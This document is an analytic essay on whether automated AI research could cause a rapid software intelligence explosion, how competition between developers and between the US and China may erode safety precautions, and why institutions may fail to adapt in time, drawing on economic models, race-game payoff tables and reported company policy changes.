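Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, uses an invented example to show how automated research could speed up or slow down. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes four, they need two months and the pace stays the same.

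Davidson and Eth's mathematical model uses an equation that economists developed for technology in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is research labour. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. The equation then becomes:

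dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The return to research, *r*, is λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. With the values swapped, *r* is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. Davidson and Eth guess that software efficiency might double every month or two once AI does all the research. If the first doubling takes one month, the equation gives these results:

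| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 7.2 months | 20 months | 8.4 years |

Even in the slowest case, efficiency rises a thousandfold in under two years. The same gain would take five years at the six-month doubling time that Davidson and Eth estimate for recent progress. If *r* is below 1, progress from the loop eventually slows, but it could still be very fast for the first year or two.

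When *r* is 1.5, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He takes an infinite result as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take effect before then.

He also points out that in this version of the model the AIs become more numerous but not smarter, which is a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as a rough lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter. Davidson and Eth add that a developer can use more efficient training methods to build a more capable model on the same chips. But nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth, so we cannot use the equation to predict when the AIs would become superintelligent.

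Automated AI research could start with a very large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Davidson, Eth and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote the paper. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher needs no more computing power than today's models. Davidson and Eth warn that the first such systems might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

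### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how often software efficiency doubled with how often research effort doubled. The results vary widely between fields. Davidson and Eth cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. They chose a range of 1 to 4 for AI software, partly to allow for improvements that these figures don't include, such as better ways of using a finished model. They then cut it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which the loop in their model lacks.

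Epoch AI later published new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Language models are also the only field whose entire 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is above 1. The other two intervals start at 0.73 and 0.38.

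Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out a timetable. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

The value of λ in this calculation looks suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same lengthens the 17 months to only about 23. But if growth in chips has inflated *r* as well, the true value of *r* could be below 1, in which case the acceleration would never start.

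Measuring research effort is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, but ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a design inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that effort, while adding all vision papers includes much irrelevant work. And economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, not by orders of magnitude.

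*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the loop to sustain itself. In the paper's data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next doubling to come at least as quickly, that gain has to roughly double the effective amount of research, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

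Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has made engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true average is below 9%.

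However, they also think the gain per point has been rising, which an average can hide. If the last eight points had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Their calculation is fairly good evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself for most of 2025, but it provides little evidence about late 2026.

### Do more researchers need more chips?

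An automated researcher still has to test its ideas, and tests use chips. Better thinking might reduce the number of chips needed. With enough researchers, a company could catch more bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

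Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace chips. Labour can largely replace chips when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much even unlimited labour can speed up research. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives an example with an elasticity of 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips have equal weight in the formula, the limit falls to 4 times at an elasticity of 0.67 and 2 times at 0.5. A thirtyfold speed-up would still fit years of progress into months, so the exact elasticity matters a great deal.

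Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computation became much cheaper relative to wages. The answer depended on how they counted:

- **Raw computing power.** The elasticity was 2.58, so labour can easily replace chips.
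- **Experiments close to the size of the leading models.** The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the leading models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive even as each unit of computation became cheaper. In the version that uses full-sized experiments, better software does not help, because it makes experiments more efficient but raises the standard for a leading model by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible.

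Neither figure is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on chips used for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second result could be "badly wrong" if it changed.

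Epoch AI had already said that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly researchers depend on experiments. In a later article, Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which more labour can always speed up research, but by less when the supply of chips is fixed. They estimate that two-thirds of research spending goes on computation. Labour then contributes a third of the total effect, so they divide *r* by three. Their central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop slows down in all three fields.

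The best counterargument is that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to make such predictions doesn't remove the bottleneck. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but those experiments still need more chips as its models grow. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Some improvements may also work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computation but fairly small ones otherwise.

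### Training time and leftover tasks

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each round of AI improvement takes a fixed time like this, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round. It can still be extremely fast, since a tenfold gain every three months is a ten-thousandfold gain in a year.

Developers could also shorten training runs. Davidson and Eth suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. It could also keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time either approach could save.

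AI will probably automate some parts of AI research before others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related point that more efficient AI provides more labour for tasks AI can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the number of tasks left to people.

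In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine these considerations. They guess that the loop has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These guesses depend on the same uncertain estimates of *r*. Nobody knows, either, how many years of progress separate a superhuman AI researcher from superintelligence.

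### Would the gains reach other kinds of work?

The loop only requires AI to be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones could improve rapidly while the broad ones improve at their old pace. Tadepalli doubts the step from narrow to broad capabilities, while Lifland and colleagues expect it to be short.

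The argument for a gap between automated AI research and superintelligence is that useful feedback is harder to get in many other fields. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in some AI research, where an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous answer. Business decisions provide even less useful feedback for training an AI, since their results may take years to appear and depend on many other factors.

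Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues mention an AI-written paper that passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. If AI continues to struggle with open-ended research, that would hinder its ability to improve AI as well as to advance other fields.

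The gains could spread even if AI does not find a computer-checkable version of every job. A superhuman AI researcher could look for methods that need fewer examples, as Kokotajlo expects, or that keep learning while the model is in use. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might discover such methods while trying to raise its test scores, and that this could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. AI could also design better training exercises for work that is hard to score.

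The record in mathematics supports both sides. In three years, AI went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, so AI can surpass the best humans very quickly once a field has good feedback. But proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check, so mathematics is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress in law, management or medicine.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a better test of whether progress spreads to work that no program can mark. It gives AI agents projects that freelancers were paid to do, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI therefore improved very quickly at such work before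 anyone had a superhuman AI researcher.

The index also shows that even the best model falls short of the professional on most projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21% of the projects, within months of the company's breakthrough in mathematics. Freelance projects also suit AI fairly well, because a client has already decided what is needed and the whole job happens on a computer. The index does not test whether AI can gather new data in a laboratory or a hospital, where the feedback argument is strongest.

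### Chips, power and money

A loop driven only by software could start without new chips, but it could not go on forever, because fixed hardware limits what software can do. As AI approaches that limit, *r* will fall below 1. Davidson and Eth see no reason to think the limit is only slightly above human level. They expect developers to train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that AI could learn much more efficiently.

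If experiments need ever more chips, the pace of progress depends on factories, power supplies and investors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and they list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits on further growth. Politics may also limit it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

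Hardware also has a feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can help design those chips. But new factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can use better software almost immediately. A loop that depends on new hardware could still lead to superintelligence, but probably over years rather than months.

### Telling a fast loop from a slow one

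*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not prove that acceleration will last. A single fast year at Anthropic would fit either a lasting loop or a growth spurt. More specific observations could help to distinguish them:

| What to observe | If the loop is fast | If the loop is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point on the capabilities index | Stays above about 15% | Stays below 15%, or rises briefly and falls back |
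| Time between generations of models | Keeps shrinking | Stays at several months |
| Software progress when chips for experiments stop growing | Continues | Fades |
| Small experiments | Predict full-scale results increasingly well | Need repeating at close to full size |
| Research tasks left to people | Disappear in every part of the work | Shrink to a few that hold up the rest |
| Work without checkable answers | Improves soon after AI research does | Falls further behind |

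Outsiders can follow the last of these through tests such as the Remote Labor Index. Tracking most of the others requires data that only developers have. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on how much developers spend on running AI as a researcher. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it is still very small.

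Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. This would test the experiment bottleneck directly, but it would be expensive at the scale of the leading models. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

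## Does competition make AI development faster and less careful?

A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to train its next model sooner and test it less, even if it would prefer everyone to go slowly. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can go slowly or fast. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 4% if both go slowly, 20% if one goes fast and 30% if both do. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, while a fast developer beats a slow one nine times in ten. If both go slowly, each can therefore expect 0.96 × 0.5 × 100, or 48. The same calculation gives the other figures:

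| A developer's choice | Expected gain if the rival goes slowly | Expected gain if the rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 48 | 8 |
| Go fast | 72 | 35 |

Each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and expect 35 each, although they would expect 48 each if both slowed down. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that slows down while its rival goes fast expects only 8.

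So far, a disaster has been no worse for a developer than losing the race. Suppose that a disaster also makes each developer lose a further 200. If its rival goes slowly, going slowly is now worth 40 to a developer and going fast is worth 32. If its rival goes fast, going fast is still better, at −25 instead of −32. So each developer wants to slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same. If the further loss is 300, going slowly is better whatever the rival does.

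In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found all three situations in a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. They also found a fourth, in which the leading state prefers to pause but the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race was most likely when the two states were nearly level. The researchers argue that polls and expert statements show growing fear of losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive. But governments may not share their citizens' fears.

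*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result by assuming that states value being ahead of their rivals more than they value safety, so a state that pauses alone always loses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the AI, so both states have good reason to avoid one.

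### How teams trade safety for speed

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

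A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival that would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e*. However, the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up 1/*n* of the total. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

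*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then counts for more in the race and cutting corners for less. (If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

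| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because they can then tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has no other way to win. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas one with a long lead can be careful without losing it.

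Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but not always. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out some reasons for caution, because it assumes that teams never consider a disaster worse than a hated rival's success, and that the race happens only once, so no team can reward another for holding back.

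### Models in which caution pays

Customers might punish carelessness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If this risk were added to the first table above, a fast developer with more than a one-in-three chance of being found out would have its expected gain against a slow rival fall from 72 to below 48, and it would do better to go slowly.

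*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. This is presumably because firms that can see each other's progress can respond when one of them speeds up. Armstrong found the reverse, that information about rivals' capabilities can do harm.

In Gan's model, companies would stop racing if they all published their research immediately. Knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to hurry, but neither can get ahead if each has all of the other's methods. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that publication also helps foreign rivals.

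Gan estimates how a race might affect the risk of catastrophe when three companies divide their chips between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If they race, they take 18 months to get from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three follow the same limit on capability research, this takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

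However, the 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. He also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would use half of their chips for capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common limit could achieve if companies race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. It also assumes that safety researchers would use the extra time well. If they learned nothing, going slowly could mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

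Some researchers have studied races by having people play them as games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose each round between a safe move, which costs money and advances them one step, and an unsafe move, which advances them one and a half. Each unsafe move adds to the risk that the winner suffers a setback at the end. In a similar experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players made more unsafe moves when they were behind. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices once the analysis accounted for their position and the earlier moves. Games leave out the lawyers, regulators and reputations that restrain real companies, but this result suggests that replacing reckless managers with cautious ones would not be enough to end a race.

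### What developers have actually done

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer loosening a commitment and citing its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

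In its longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on other problems. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It might also later need safeguards that could be impossible for one company to provide, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the honesty but concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

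In April 2025, OpenAI also revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, describes shortened testing as a common response to a rival's breakthrough.

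Developers also sometimes show restraint. Anthropic has delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused some model launches.

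Along with the delay, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The payoff table predicts roughly this gap between what he will do alone and what he wants everyone to do, although a strict prisoner's dilemma would produce no waiting period at all.

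These cases show that developers take their rivals into account when they decide how careful to be. It is harder to tell how much competition changes the decision. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise can blame its rivals, and nobody knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without rivals.

### Investors and the stock market

American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, and they need revenue from better models to pay for them. A company that slowed its work on better models could still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. But customers may leave if a rival's model is clearly better, so a company with large bills is less able to slow down.

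A stock market listing could add to this pressure, because shareholders can sell as soon as they think a company is falling behind. Anthropic is an early test, because it announced its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading.

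Investors evidently did not panic, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Six weeks is also a short delay, and shareholders might react differently to a long one that let a rival take the lead. Anthropic has some legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public mission as well as shareholders' returns. But it still needs investors' money for chips.

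### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei argues that competition can encourage responsible practices, through what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

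There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's account of his recruits. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies now also use filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. But companies can adopt these measures and still develop at full speed, and so far the race to the top has done more to spread safeguards than to slow development. Anthropic had also hoped that its danger thresholds would lead other companies and governments to act together, but it acknowledges that this mostly did not happen.

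Amodei accepts that his strategy has a drawback. Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but getting ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also warned in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom".

Some arguments for competition have little to do with accidents. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. *Built for broad benefit*, also from OpenAI, adds that when power is widely spread, more of the world can help build defences against AI's dangers. But OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern that late-stage AI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

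The race models cannot settle whether AI teams should merge. Merging looks better in Armstrong's model because the only harm included is the risk of disaster. A single developer would have nobody to race, but its owners or its government might gain more power than anyone could check.

### How close is China?

In August 2026 Epoch AI obtained satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the group estimated the site's computing power. The group worked out how much electricity the buildings could use from the size and number of their cooling units, then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. Three of the four AI buildings appeared to be running.

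The result was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

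Chips limit China more than electricity does. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, write that China's vast expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the US. But American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the performance of an H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that its chips provide roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

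Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting chips abroad. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), reports an estimate that they had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year, with 2.8 million forecast for the end of 2027. This year's figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. In November, according to Parekh, American officials and AI companies moved to block rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Amodei already puts the lead higher, writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

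Chip controls have an uncertain effect on how careful development is. In Armstrong's model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities chooses more safety as its lead grows, so controls could let American companies slow down. But safety falls as enmity rises, and China may see the controls as a hostile act. American companies would also still be competing with each other.

### A race that people talk into being

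Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that, contrary to American fears, China's government is not aiming to build AGI or superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI, but the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. In an article for a state newspaper, China's main economic planning body compared AI to electricity and the steam engine.

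Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all talked about AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may not reflect low ambition, because companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips have to concentrate on efficiency. The government's plans could also change if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

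Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. His argument fits the version of the invented example in which a disaster means a further loss of 200. In that version, each side can expect to do better by going slowly only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the other will too. If American officials become convinced that China is racing, they will race, and Chinese officials will then have good reason to do the same.

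Talk of an AI race between the United States and China may already be making it harder to argue for safety rules. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had this effect in China. Some Americans also benefit from describing AI development as a race. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These motives don't show whether China is racing, because people can benefit from a warning that is true.

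### Is falling behind the greater danger?

In a passage that *Against Racing to AGI* quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival will be at stake. On this view, a careful country that slows down alone lets a less careful or more repressive government build superintelligence first, and perhaps keep its power permanently, whereas a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Amodei shares part of this view. He wants to slow down but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

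The argument for racing is strongest if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate all the others. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether it could. Lawfare argues that the race has no end point and that rivals quickly copy advances in AI. If so, coming second is less dangerous than Aschenbrenner fears, but an American lead is also harder to keep.

A decisive advantage would not make racing safe either. If the winner cannot control its AI, it matters little which country built it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in that position might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

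How much the United States can slow down alone therefore depends on the size of its lead. By Amodei's figures, a six-week delay across all American developers would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The common limit in Gan's example would add 51 months, at least four times the lead, so the United States could stay ahead at that pace only if China slowed down too.

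## Why might society fail to adapt in time?

Competition keeps developers moving quickly, so the laws, agencies and security teams that limit AI's harms have to move quickly too. The argument that they will be too slow has three premises:

1. AI capabilities improve a great deal within months.
2. Institutions take years to respond.
3. Some of the harms that AI could cause are permanent.

If all three premises are true, protection against some of the permanent harms will come too late. The argument would be much less worrying without the third premise, because societies normally learn from accidents, and a late fix is still worth having when people can repair the damage.

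The argument also depends on institutions waiting until they can see a problem. A government that prepared well in advance could act slowly and still adapt in time, so anyone who makes the argument has to explain why preparing is so hard.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation in *The social control of technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge blamed this inflexibility on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale.

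*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, they are that a technology has an early stage and a late one, that people learn its effects only in the late stage, and that somebody has the power to steer it in the early stage. The assumption about knowledge is only partly true of AI. I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, long before anyone could build the machine he had in mind, but legislators can't work out which rules to write from such a general warning.

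Waiting may not help either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge described, and cites other scholars who emphasize uncertainty more than timing. If the uncertainty persists, a government that waits loses control and learns little.

Writers on technology law call the gap between technical and legal change the "pacing problem". The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes a common version of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". According to the article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer considers Collingridge's dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with an implied solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. But early control can also block useful technologies to prevent harms that would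 never have happened.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He recommended spending less effort on predicting a technology's effects and more on making decisions that people can later reverse or correct. For AI, that might mean offering a new model only through the developer's own servers at first, so that the developer can withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy.

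### A century of progress in a decade

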